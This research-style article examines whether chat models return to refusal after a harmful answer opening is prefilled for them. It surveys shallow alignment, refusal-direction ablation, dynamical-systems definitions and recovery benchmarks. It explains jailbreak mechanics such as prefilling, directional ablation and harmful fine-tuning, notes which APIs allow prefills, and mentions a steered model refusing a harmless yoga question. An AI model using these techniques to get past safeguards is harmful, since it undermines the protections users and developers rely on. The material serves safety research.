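# Is Refusal an Attractor? How Language Models Recover, or Fail to Recover, After Being Made to Start Complying

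## How chat models refuse, and how an answer can be started for them

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next fragment of a text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation, follow instructions and turn down some requests. An assistant asked how to break into a house will usually decline. But if someone else writes the first few words of a helpful answer and leaves the model to finish it, the model often does, though it sometimes breaks off and declines after all. Whether this return to refusing means that refusal is an attractor (a state toward which a system returns after a disturbance) depends on how these models produce text and on what happens inside the network while they do.

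### One token at a time

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Take a request x and the answer tokens y_1 to y_{t-1} that already exist. The network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next:

P(y_t | x, y_1 ... y_{t-1})

The vertical bar means "given". A sampling program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. This is called autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

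Sampling involves chance, so the same request can lead to different answers. Researchers who want repeatable results often use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. With either method, a token stays in the text once it is chosen, and every later probability depends on it. A model can write "on second thought" and change course, but it cannot delete what it has already written.

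A conversation is also a sequence of tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run open models, every model of this type continues a token sequence, whether or not it has been trained to chat. Special tokens structure the sequence as a dialogue by marking who is speaking. The ones that mark where the model's answer begins form the assistant header. If the software leaves the header out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Some formats have no separate header, and the mark that closes the user's message also marks where the answer begins.

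### Where refusals come from

Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of text. This pretraining produces a base model, which does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 69% of them and the base Gemma model to 85%, compared with 0% and 2% for the chat versions.

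Two kinds of training account for most of the difference. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example requests with good answers and adjust the network to make each token of those answers more probable. For each example, they minimise the sum over t of −log P(y_t | x, y_1 ... y_{t-1}), where the y's are the tokens of the answer. In preference training, people or a scoring model rate answers, and the training makes the better ones more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this with answers the model itself has generated. Direct preference optimization trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

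Both methods teach refusal mostly through answers that refuse from the first word, so models learn to start their refusals with the same few phrases. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions they tested, and the chat version of Gemma opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

Refusals that begin halfway through an answer hardly occur in training. People who write example answers by hand would not naturally start helping with a crime and then decline. Reinforcement learning does not fill the gap, because it scores what the model generates, and a model that already opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening to penalise. The training data therefore contain many harmful requests with no answer yet, but very few with a partial answer. Qi and colleagues argue that this leads to shallow alignment, in which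 the effect of safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens.

The opening words of an answer strongly affect what follows, even in models without safety training. When the same researchers started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% for Llama and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. These models had learned from ordinary text that such an apology is rarely followed by instructions.

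### Starting the answer for the model

That experiment used a prefill: opening tokens of the model's answer that someone else has written and that the model must continue. In ordinary generation the sampler chooses y_1, then y_2, and so on. With a prefill, the experimenter fixes y_1 to y_k and the sampler starts at y_{k+1}, drawing from

P(y_{k+1} | x, y_1 ... y_k)

The number k is the prefill depth. A harmful prefill is one that begins to comply with a harmful request.

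Mistral AI's guide *Prefix Use Cases* contains a harmless example. A user writes "Hi there!" and the model returns the greeting. The programmer then places the words "I'm kind" after the assistant header, and the model continues the sentence with "and new here, so please bear with me if I make any mistakes".

A model treats a prefill as its own words in the sense that it computes the same probabilities for the next token whether it sampled the earlier tokens itself or someone else supplied them. In this example, the network receives the user's greeting, the assistant header, and the tokens for "I'm kind", which is exactly the sequence it would have received if the model had sampled "I'm kind" itself. The input doesn't separately record who wrote each token, and only a token's position after the header identifies it as part of the answer.

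The wording can still reveal the prefill, because a model's own text has characteristic statistical patterns. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is low when the next-token probabilities concentrate on a few candidates and high when they spread over many. In chat-trained models, entropy was three to four times lower when the model continued its own text than when it continued text from elsewhere. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model read its own answers and those of four other models, the chat version showed a clear entropy gap between the two and the base version showed almost none.

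Asking the model directly gives less consistent results. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, wrote harmless either-or questions and kept those on which a model gave a stable answer across seven rephrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. When asked a follow-up question, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions as not its own, depending on their position, and it never said it hadn't written its own text. The rates were higher under more elaborate questioning.

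One of their examples, on a harmless subject, looks a lot like a recovery. Asked to choose between independent and blockbuster games, Claude Opus 4.5 normally picks the independent ones. The experimenters began its answer with praise for blockbusters, and the model continued the praise, then said its own preference leaned toward independent games. This may not mean the model noticed that someone had tampered with its answer. Wang and colleagues found that, across models, the rate of detection and the rate of turning back were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). With inserted answer openings, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but went along with it in 28% of trials, and turned back without flagging it in 12%.

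Anyone who runs a model with open weights, meaning its parameters can be downloaded, can set a prefill because they control the whole token sequence. Hugging Face builds the option into its standard software. For a model on a company's servers, the programming interface has to allow prefills. Mistral AI offers them, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek offers them as a beta setting in its *Chat Completions API*. Huawei Cloud supports them for models that it hosts. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accept prefills through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models.

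Anthropic, by contrast, has dropped support for prefills in its newer models. In *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from the period of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it recommended them for fixing the format of an answer or keeping a character consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 no longer supports them, according to the February entry in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Later Claude versions don't either, according to *append trailing user message*, a documentation page for the third-party software Agno. Outsiders can therefore run prefill experiments freely on open models, but not on the newest Claude models.

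### Hidden states, probes and steering

Counting how often a model returns to refusal does not explain why it returns. For that, researchers look at the numbers inside the network. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and then passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is its hidden state, also called an activation. Writing h_i for the hidden state of the token at position i, each layer performs two additions:

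h_i ← h_i + Attention(h_1 ... h_i)

h_i ← h_i + MLP(h_i)

The attention step brings in information from earlier positions, which is how a request or a prefill affects much later tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the most recent token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states. To build one for harmfulness, a researcher runs the model on requests labeled "harmful" or "harmless", stores the hidden states at some layer, and fits a weighted sum of their entries that separates the two groups. If the probe works on new requests, the information is present at that layer, but the network may not use it. Asvin G. and Lindsey could easily decode several quantities related to a model's uncertainty from its hidden states, yet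 changing the hidden states along the corresponding curve barely changed the model's actual uncertainty. The representation they found for surprise at the latest input token did affect the output.

In steering, the researcher adds a vector v to the hidden states while the model is running, h ← h + αv, where α sets the strength, and watches whether the behaviour changes. A related intervention, directional ablation, deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along a chosen direction, h ← h − (h · r)r, where r is a vector of length one in that direction. If deleting a direction stops a behaviour and adding it produces the behaviour, that is much better evidence that the direction has a causal role than a successful probe is.

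Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report the best-known result of this kind in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. They did this at every layer and every template token between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, and kept the single difference vector that worked best on separate test instructions. Ablating its direction at all layers and positions made the models comply with most of the harmful requests they had refused. Adding the vector at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

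Arditi and colleagues took these averages after the request was complete but before the model had produced any answer tokens. This matters for studying prefills because a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests at that point may not have the same value or effect thirty tokens into an answer that has begun to comply.

Later work found more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They found cones, which are regions of the space in which every direction controls refusal, and also separate directions where intervening on one does not affect the others. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a direction for each of 11 sets of requests, from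 hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In a Gemma model, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

The original finding still holds fairly well, though in a narrower form. Joad and colleagues report that steering along any of their 11 directions had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Ablation distinguished the types of refusal better. Removing the safety direction largely abolished safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety sets, such as those that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. A single direction is therefore still a good way to control refusal of harmful requests, but it poorly describes everything the network represents about refusal.

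Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate processes inside the network. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful while an attack suppresses the refusal.

That possibility makes the harmful prefill an interesting disturbance. The harmful request is still in the text, and through attention it can influence every later token. But the text also contains the start of a compliant answer, and text that has begun to explain something usually continues to do so. Recovery means returning to refusal despite that start, without outside help. Does the model tend to return to refusal after a harmful prefill, and if so, why?

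## What it would take for refusal to be an attractor

The word "attractor" comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time under a fixed rule. Its textbook definitions fit a pendulum much better than a chatbot's answer, which is generated in random steps and then stops, so they need some adapting before anyone can say whether refusal meets them.

### States, basins and boundaries

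A dynamical system has a state, which is all the information needed to work out what happens next, and an update rule, which turns the current state into the next one. For a marble rolling in a bowl, the state is the marble's position and velocity, and the update rule comes from the laws of motion. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, such as that of a marble at rest at the bottom of the bowl. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is also at a fixed point, but the slightest push makes it roll off and it doesn't return.

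Only the bottom of the bowl is an attractor, because friction brings the marble back there after a push. The basin of attraction is the set of all states from which the system ends up at the attractor. On a surface with two hollows, each hollow has its own basin, and the ridge between them is the basin boundary. If something keeps shaking the surface, a marble may sit in a shallow hollow for a long time and then roll out. A hollow like this is a metastable state, which someone who watches only briefly could mistake for an attractor.

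Mathematicians define attractors in different ways. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, compared several definitions and proposed one based on where most trajectories go. Under this definition, a closed set of states A is an attractor if a randomly chosen starting state has a nonzero chance of approaching A in the long run, and no smaller closed set draws in the same starting states. Milnor deliberately did not require a system that is already near A to stay near it, and this omission matters for refusal.

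### A text that grows until it stops

For a language model, the state is the whole text so far: the request, the assistant header and any answer tokens. The update rule samples one more token and adds it to the end. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that this makes any autoregressive model a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state.

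Until the text fills the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can read, every step of the chain makes the text longer, so the model can't return to an earlier state. After that, the oldest tokens drop off and states can recur. Zekri and colleagues prove that a model left running beyond that point settles into a single long-run distribution of texts, which doesn't depend on the prompt. Taken literally, this rules out refusal and compliance as separate attractors, since an earlier refusal would eventually have no effect on the distribution. Chat answers normally end long before this happens, so the relevant theory is about behavior over a limited time.

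Refusal therefore has to be a set of states, R, rather than a fixed point. R contains every text whose latest sentences decline the request. A refusal in the first sentence and a refusal after thirty tokens of compliance are different texts, but both belong to R. In practice, researchers use a list of phrases or a second model to determine which texts belong, and some cases are awkward. For example, an answer that declines but then supplies the instructions enters R and then leaves it.

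Lindner and Hellmann (2018) also note in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* that the usual notions of attractor and basin lose their meaning in a random system, because the same starting state can lead to different ends. They replace the yes-or-no question of whether a state belongs to a basin with a probability called the committor, which is the chance that a process reaches one set of states before another.

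For a chat model, let q(s) be the probability that a text in state s ends in refusal, meaning that the model produces its end-of-answer token while the text is in R. A finished refusal has q = 1 and any other finished answer has q = 0. For unfinished texts,

q(s) = Σ_v P(v | s) q(s + v)

where v runs over the vocabulary and s + v is the text with token v added. In words, the chance of ending in refusal is the average of the chances after each possible next token, weighted by how probable that token is. *Efficient estimation of rare-event kinetics* (2014) gives the equivalent equations for any finite Markov chain. Nobody can solve them for a real language model, because there are far too many possible texts. But estimating q for one particular text is easy: fix the text, let the model finish it a hundred times, and count the refusals.

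The basin of refusal is then the set of texts with q(s) above 0.5, and at its boundary refusal is as likely as not. The cutoff is a convention, but a natural one. A harmful request with no answer yet usually lies deep inside the basin, since safety-trained models refuse most such requests. A harmful prefill moves the text to a new state with its own q. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so q is always 0 or 1 and the basin has a sharp edge again. The same model can thus have somewhat different basins under sampling and greedy decoding.

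Experiments often stop the model after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the answer is finished. *Extending Transition Path Theory* (2020) covers processes with this kind of time limit, and its version of the committor includes only arrivals within the limit. A study that generates 50 tokens after a prefill measures the chance of refusal within those 50 tokens, which may be far lower than the chance that the model would eventually refuse if allowed to continue.

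The equation for q implies that q, averaged over the possible next tokens, does not change. It jumps to 1 when an answer finishes as a refusal, but it falls when an answer finishes without refusing or becomes less likely to refuse, and these changes cancel exactly. So a pull toward refusal can appear as a rise in the share of answers that have already begun to refuse, but not as a rise in the average q while the model writes.

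A model's recovery also differs from a marble's because the prefill stays in the text, whereas a marble that has rolled back to the bottom of its bowl keeps no trace of the push. A model that recovers therefore does so while the disturbance is still present.

### Replacing the text with a hidden state

Some researchers avoid the growing text by describing the model with something of fixed size. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, begin with an exact state, the key-value cache, which stores what the attention steps need from every earlier token. Because the cache also grows, they replace it with one vector z_t, the hidden state of the latest token at a chosen layer. They also assume greedy decoding. The update rule becomes

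z_{t+1} = f(z_t)

They then look for the backward reachable tube, the set of hidden states from which the model will produce harmful text within a given number of tokens. This set is close to a basin for harmful output with the randomness taken out.

The simplification makes the problem manageable, but it loses information. The next hidden state depends on the whole cache, so two texts could share z_t and still continue differently. A hidden state at one layer can therefore only approximate the true state of the system.

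The tube also differs from a basin defined by how the answer ends, because it includes any state from which harmful text appears at any point in the answer. An answer that gives dangerous instructions for two paragraphs and then apologises passes through the harmful region, although it ends in refusal and so has q = 1. Karnik and Bansal also trained a simpler version that uses only the finished text and is closer to q. The tube is more relevant for someone worried about the two paragraphs of instructions.

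### How fast a return has to be

A small model with made-up numbers shows how much depends on time. Suppose that a language model which has started to comply has the same chance h of switching to refusal at every token, and that it never switches back. The chance that it recovers within n tokens is

1 − (1 − h)^n

With h = 0.002, or one chance in 500 per token, the middle column of the table gives the result if the compliant answer could go on forever. The right-hand column gives the result if the compliant answer also has a 0.002 chance of ending at each token.

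| Tokens generated | Recovered, if the answer never ends | Recovered, if the answer can end |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 18% | 17% |
| 500 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 49% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

Two laboratories could test this same model, one for 50 tokens and the other for 500, and correctly report recovery rates of roughly 10% and 63%, provided no answer ended before the limit. This makes it hard to compare rates from studies that generate different lengths of text.

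The bottom row shows that eventual return is a very weak requirement. If the answer never ends, the model is certain to recover for any h above zero, even one in a million. Since a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, almost any text has some chance of turning into a refusal. If eventual return were enough, nearly everything a model can write would count as an attractor.

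What matters is whether recovery comes before the end of the answer. Writing e for the chance of ending at each token, the probability that recovery comes first is

q = h / (h + e)

When h and e are both 0.002, q is 0.5, which is on the basin boundary. If compliant answers would otherwise last 100 tokens on average, e is 0.01 and q falls to about 0.17. If they would last 2,000 tokens, e is 0.0005 and q rises to 0.8. The tendency to turn back is the same in all three cases, but a model that writes longer answers has more opportunities to do so.

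Compliance in this example is metastable. It would last 500 tokens on average if the answer didn't end first, so it can look permanent in an answer of ordinary length.

In real models, h may not be constant, because each compliant token may make the next one more likely and so reduce the chance of turning back. If h began at 0.002 and fell smoothly by half every 50 tokens, total recovery would level off at about 14%, however long the model wrote. But recovery would also level off if the model recovered quickly on a few requests and never on the others. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to continue the same partial answer many times, because both can produce the same average over many requests.

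### The same idea as log-odds

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, define a basin of safe answers in nearly the same way. They study diffusion language models, which start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill it in over many steps, without having to go from left to right. Their "Safety Energy Gap" is

ΔE = log [P(final answer is safe) / P(final answer is harmful)]

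An unfinished answer is in the safe basin if the gap is positive and in the harmful basin if it is negative. If every finished answer were either a refusal or harmful, ΔE would equal log(q / (1 − q)). The gap would then be about 2.2 when q is 0.9, zero (the boundary) when q is 0.5, and about −2.2 when q is 0.1. "Energy" in this definition is a name for the log-odds and doesn't imply any further pull or barrier. The two measures differ because Bach and colleagues also count harmless completions as safe.

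They can't compute the gap directly, so they use a practical measure that is less like q. It compares the probability of 36 typical refusal tokens, such as "sorry", with that of 32 typical compliance tokens at the blank positions. Before a diffusion model has filled in anything, this comparison covers the whole answer. In an autoregressive model, a similar comparison would cover only the next token, which can be very misleading. In the example with h and e at 0.002, the log-odds of starting to refuse at the next token are about −6.2, so the model looks very likely to keep complying. But the log-odds of refusing before the answer ends are zero, which puts the model on the edge of the basin.

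The proxy is also less reliable on disturbed answers in diffusion models. Bach and colleagues checked how often it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. For plain harmful requests, the proxy did so 86% to 90% of the time. When an attacker had put tokens into the answer beforehand, the figure fell to between 15% and 49%, depending on the model and the attack. The inserted tokens had changed the probabilities that the proxy uses.

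### Hard to leave and easy to return to

Calling refusal an attractor could mean either of two things. Refusal could be absorbing, meaning that a model that starts to refuse doesn't go back to complying. Or it could be attracting, meaning that a model that starts to comply tends to return to refusing. A strong attractor in the everyday sense has both properties, but neither implies the other.

Milnor gives examples of stability without attraction and of attraction without stability. In the first, circles surround a central point, with smaller and smaller ones closer in. The update rule leaves every point on a circle where it is and pushes every point between circles slightly outward. The centre is stable because a state that begins near it can't get past the next circle. But it attracts nothing, because no state that begins elsewhere ever moves to it.

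The opposite example is a rule that moves points around a circle in one direction, with one fixed point. All points eventually approach the fixed point, so it is an attractor, but a point just past it has to travel nearly the whole circle to return. The first example is like a model that never abandons a refusal but can't return to one after a harmful prefill. The second is like a model that readily returns to refusing but is just as readily persuaded to stop again.

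The most explicit mathematical treatment of refusal as a stable state mostly concerns the absorbing property. In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask how far into an answer safety training should teach a model to refuse. Their definition of safety appropriately covers behavior over time, since it bounds the probability of ever reaching a harmful state. But they also assume that refusal is absorbing, meaning that once a text contains a refusal, either the answer ends or the model stays in refusal. Their main theorem describes how repeated training could bring a refusal state close to being absorbing.

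Their example has only two states, with these chances of moving at each step:

| | To refusal | To non-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| From refusal | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| From non-refusal | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Call this table Q_0. Training adds a multiple of a second table, B, whose top row is (+1, −1) and whose bottom row is (0, 0). Each round adds less than the one before:

Q_T = Q_0 + α (1 + γ + γ² + ... + γ^T) B

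Kao and colleagues set α to 0.081, γ to 0.9 and T to 65. The sum in brackets is then almost 10, so training adds about 0.81 to the chance of staying in refusal and subtracts the same amount from the chance of leaving. The top row becomes 1.51 and −0.51, which can't be probabilities.

They recognise that large updates cause this problem and add a repair step, which sets negative entries to zero and rescales each row to sum to one. After the repair, the top row is 1 and 0, so refusal is absorbing. The result therefore depends on the repair. A smaller α of 0.03 would bring the chance of staying to almost exactly 1 without the repair, and the proof in their appendix chooses α this way. But the theorem's condition requires α to exceed 0.08 in this example, which rules out that choice.

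The bottom row matters more for prefills, and training doesn't change it. Both before and after training, a model in the non-refusal state has a 0.2 chance of moving to refusal at each step, so the average wait is five steps. Under the theorem, training makes a model more likely to stay in refusal without making it more likely to return there.

Final outcomes still improve. Starting from non-refusal, the original chain has a 39% chance of being in refusal after five steps. With an absorbing refusal state, the chance is 67%, because the model no longer leaves refusal after returning to it. Someone who looked only at how answers ended could easily mistake this for the model getting better at returning to refusal.

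Kao and colleagues also analyse a version of training that rotates the update among the states. Their example has one refusal state and two non-refusal states, from which the chances of moving to refusal start at 0.1 and 0.2. After three rounds, refusal is fully absorbing, and both of those chances have fallen to zero. One of the non-refusal states has also become absorbing, which they warn could make the model less useful. Refusal is now like the centre of Milnor's circles, because a model that starts out complying can never reach it.

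Real training may not work this way, because a neural network doesn't store a separate row of probabilities for each state, and changing its response to one kind of text usually changes its response to others. Kao and colleagues also trained small open models. Gemma 2B's safety score on 330 harmful instructions averaged 0.42 after training on ordinary refusal examples and 0.61 after training on rotated ones. But scores for whole answers can't show whether the models left refusal less often, returned to it more often, or just started there more often.

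### Other meanings of "attractor" and "basin"

Several papers use the same vocabulary for things that don't involve a return to refusal over the course of an answer.

One kind of movement happens across a network's layers. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, gave Llama 3.1 8B differently worded questions about the same fictional world. The hidden states began far apart and came close together by layer 24. They propose that the layers act like repeated contractions, which are maps that bring points closer together, and that each concept has its own attractor. Each layer is one time step in this system, and the count restarts with every token. A model might gather all harmful requests into one region by layer 24 and then comply with them all. Chytas and Singh suggest that later tokens keep the hidden states near the same region, but this would still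 be a claim about the text's topic, not about refusal.

A basin can also be a region on a map of prompts. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) arranged prompts on a grid by how indirectly they made a request and how much authority the user claimed. Their "behavioral attraction basins" are connected regions where the harm score of the answers exceeds 0.5. For Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 filled cells were above this level, while GPT-5-Mini had none. Like a basin of attraction, the map groups starting points by where they lead, but it includes no disturbance partway through an answer, and a prompt does not move across the grid as the model writes.

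People may also call a phrase an attractor when it draws a model toward compliance, as an agreeable opening does. In dynamical systems terms, such a phrase is a disturbance that puts the text into a different state. Showing that compliance is an attractor would take further evidence, such as answers that start to refuse and then drift back to helping.

The closest parallel to the refusal question concerns false statements. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, claims that a model which starts to make something up has entered an attractor basin, in this case one where the movement is across generated tokens. Akarlar ran Qwen2.5-1.5B 20 times on each of 61 prompts, and 27 of the prompts produced both correct and made-up answers. On eight of these, Akarlar copied a hidden state from one kind of run into the other. Copying a single state from a false run corrupted a correct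 answer in up to 87.5% of trials, while copying one from a correct run fixed a false answer in at most 33.3%. Fixing false answers worked better when the copying continued for four tokens. Akarlar concludes that the false basin is easy to enter and hard to leave.

Disturbing the system in both directions and comparing the results gives better evidence than a recovery rate alone, but here it only weakly supports an attractor. Each figure comes from 24 trials, and only 10.4% of untouched reruns gave a correct answer, so the model already tended to answer these prompts incorrectly. The control experiments all test whether false answers can be corrected. Without a matching control for correct answers, many other kinds of interference might derail them just as often.

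### Four tests for refusal

The definitions suggest four things to look for in experiments on refusal.

An attractor draws the system back from a whole region of states, so a model should return to refusal after many different disturbances. If it recovers after one harmful opening but not after others of similar length and content, it may have learned to react to that particular wording. Experiments should vary the request and the prefill's content and length, and ideally disturb the hidden states as well. The disturbance has to stop before measurement starts, because steering the model at every token changes the update rule, and the experiment then measures a different system.

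If refusal is an attractor, the share of answers that have turned to refusal should keep rising as the model writes, and fast enough to matter before the answers end. A useful experiment reports refusal distances or recovery rates at several lengths, along with how many answers ended before turning to refusal. If nearly all recoveries come within the first few tokens, the model has a brief chance to escape the prefill, which is useful but is not a lasting pull toward refusal.

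*Persistence once refusing.* This test measures whether refusal is absorbing, meaning that a model keeps refusing once it starts. The experimenter has to let the model continue after the first words of refusal, since a program that stops at "I can't" will count every refusal as permanent. The experimenter can also disturb the model again after it recovers. A model can pass this test while failing both of the previous ones.

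*A pull specific to safety training.* Ordinary text prediction can make a model persist in refusal, as it did in the base models that Qi and colleagues started off with an apology, and it can also make a model persist in compliance. To find out what safety training adds, researchers need to give the same partial answers to a base model and its chat version and compare what follows. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) finds that a forced opening constrains base and chat models in much the same way, but that the chat version also has a "small learned refusal attractor". When Kwon weakened the opening's influence, the chat model moved more of the freed probability to refusal tokens than the base model did (0.24 against 0.03). This "attractor" is a pull on next-token probabilities that became visible only after this intervention, so the finding is relevant to this fourth test but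 doesn't show that the model returns to refusal by itself.

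## How often models return to refusal after a harmful opening

Published recovery rates range from 0% to 96%. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models. The rest comes from differences in the harmful opening, how long researchers let the model continue, and what they count as a return to refusal.

### The first few tokens

The idea of shallow alignment comes from comparing chat models with the base models underneath them. Qi and colleagues paired their 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers, which they generated with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They ran the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on these answers and compared, position by position, the probabilities that the two versions gave to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

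D_k = Σ_v P_chat(v | x, y_1 ... y_{k-1}) log [P_chat(v | x, y_1 ... y_{k-1}) / P_base(v | x, y_1 ... y_{k-1})]

Here v runs over the tokens in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if both versions give every token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ more.

In both families, safety training changed how the models start an answer far more than how they continue one. The divergence between the chat and base versions was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Before the answer begins, the chat version puts most of its probability on the opening of a refusal, and the base version doesn't. After a few tokens of a harmful answer, the two versions predict the next token in much the same way.

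Qi and colleagues then prefilled the chat models' responses with the first k tokens of the same harmful answers, let the models write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful. Almost none of the answers were harmful without a prefill, but the share rose quickly to more than 50% as k increased. Qi and colleagues use "deep safety alignment" for the ability to recover from a harmful start, which the models lacked.

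The KL comparison doesn't rule out a slow return to refusal. Suppose that, partway through a harmful answer, the chat version has a 0.002 chance of starting to refuse at the next token, the base version has a 0.0001 chance, and they otherwise agree. The divergence is only about 0.004, which would be easy to overlook on a chart that also shows the first few tokens. But if the chance stayed at 0.002 and no answers ended early, 63% of the chat version's answers would turn to refusal within 500 tokens, as in the earlier example, compared with 5% for the base version. Researchers have to let the models continue their answers to find out whether this happens.

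A harmful opening can also arise without a prefill. Someone who samples many answers to the same request, with settings that make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen, will sometimes get one that doesn't begin with a refusal. Qi and colleagues argue that the model then tends to keep complying for the same reason it continues a prefill. Prefill experiments are therefore relevant to ordinary generation too, although they use openings that the model itself would rarely produce.

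Fine-tuning gave further evidence that a model's protection against harmful requests depends mostly on the first tokens of its answer. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The training changed the model's predictions most at the start of the answer.

### Ten models and short openings

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) noticed that Llama2-Chat sometimes corrected itself soon after beginning a harmful answer. In *Course-Correction*, they built a benchmark called C2-Eval to measure how common this was. It contains 500 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer more than 80 tokens long, from a public dataset of answers by models in the Llama family.

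The test cuts each answer after k tokens and places the remaining fragment after the assistant header. The model then continues the fragment 20 times, with some randomness, for up to 32 new tokens. GPT-4o reads each continuation and decides whether the model corrected its course. The score at a given prefill depth is

Corr@k = average over requests of (number of corrected continuations / 20)

and the overall score is the average of Corr@10, Corr@20 and so on up to Corr@80. A full test therefore covers 80,000 continuations per model. The results, in percent, varied enormously:

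| Model | Parameters | Corrected after 10 tokens | Average over 10 to 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Instruct | 8 billion | 96 | 96 |
| Phi-3 Small | 7 billion | 95 | 89 |
| Qwen2 | 7 billion | 85 | 85 |
| Llama2-Chat | 7 billion | 67 | 62 |
| ChatGLM4 | 9 billion | 56 | 39 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 7 billion | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen2 | 72 billion | 17 | 18 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 7 billion | 16 | 15 |
| Qwen2 | 1.5 billion | 13 | 13 |
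| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 21 | 10 |

Among the four Qwen2 models, size didn't predict how often a model corrected itself. The 7-billion-parameter model did so in 85% of continuations, and the 72-billion-parameter model in only 18%. This comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the developer may not have given all four models the same safety training.

Vicuna is the only one of the ten models without known safety training. Its developers trained Llama 2, which is also the base for Llama2-Chat, on conversations shared by users. The gap between Vicuna's 15% recovery rate and Llama2-Chat's 62% suggests that safety training can produce a good deal of recovery, even if it affects the first few tokens most.

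The lowest scores may not reflect any recovery. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's decisions and found that it reported a correction in 14.6% of the cases without one and missed 15.4% of real corrections. With that false-positive rate, a model that never corrected itself would still score about 15%, close to the scores of the four weakest models. The error rates must differ between models, though, because applying these rates to Llama3-Instruct would put its true score at 117%. The table is probably right about which models score highest and lowest, but small differences between the weakest models mean little.

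Longer prefills made recovery harder for some models. ChatGLM4's score fell from 56% at 10 tokens to an average of 39%, and the smallest Qwen2 model's score fell by about half. Llama3-Instruct and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 hardly changed. The scores of Llama2-Chat and Vicuna fell at first and then rose as the prefill got longer.

Xu and colleagues investigated this rise by letting Llama2-Chat and Vicuna write up to 256 tokens. Both models corrected themselves more often with the higher limit, and the scores still tended to rise with prefill depth. The researchers also used GPT-4o to check whether each correction came before the model had finished giving the harmful answer. The proportion of corrections that came before that point fell almost steadily as the prefill got longer, so much of the rise came from models that objected only after they had finished helping. The dataset may have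 encouraged this, because an 80-token prefill almost completes an answer that is only slightly longer, and a warning is a natural way to end it. A longer harmful text may also make the harm easier for the model to recognise.

Recovery also depended on the request. Llama2-Chat returned to refusal more often on severe and medium harms, such as violence and cybercrime, than on milder ones, such as insults and copyright violations. If refusal is an attractor for this model, it is a stronger one for some kinds of request than for others.

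### Prefills of up to 2,500 tokens

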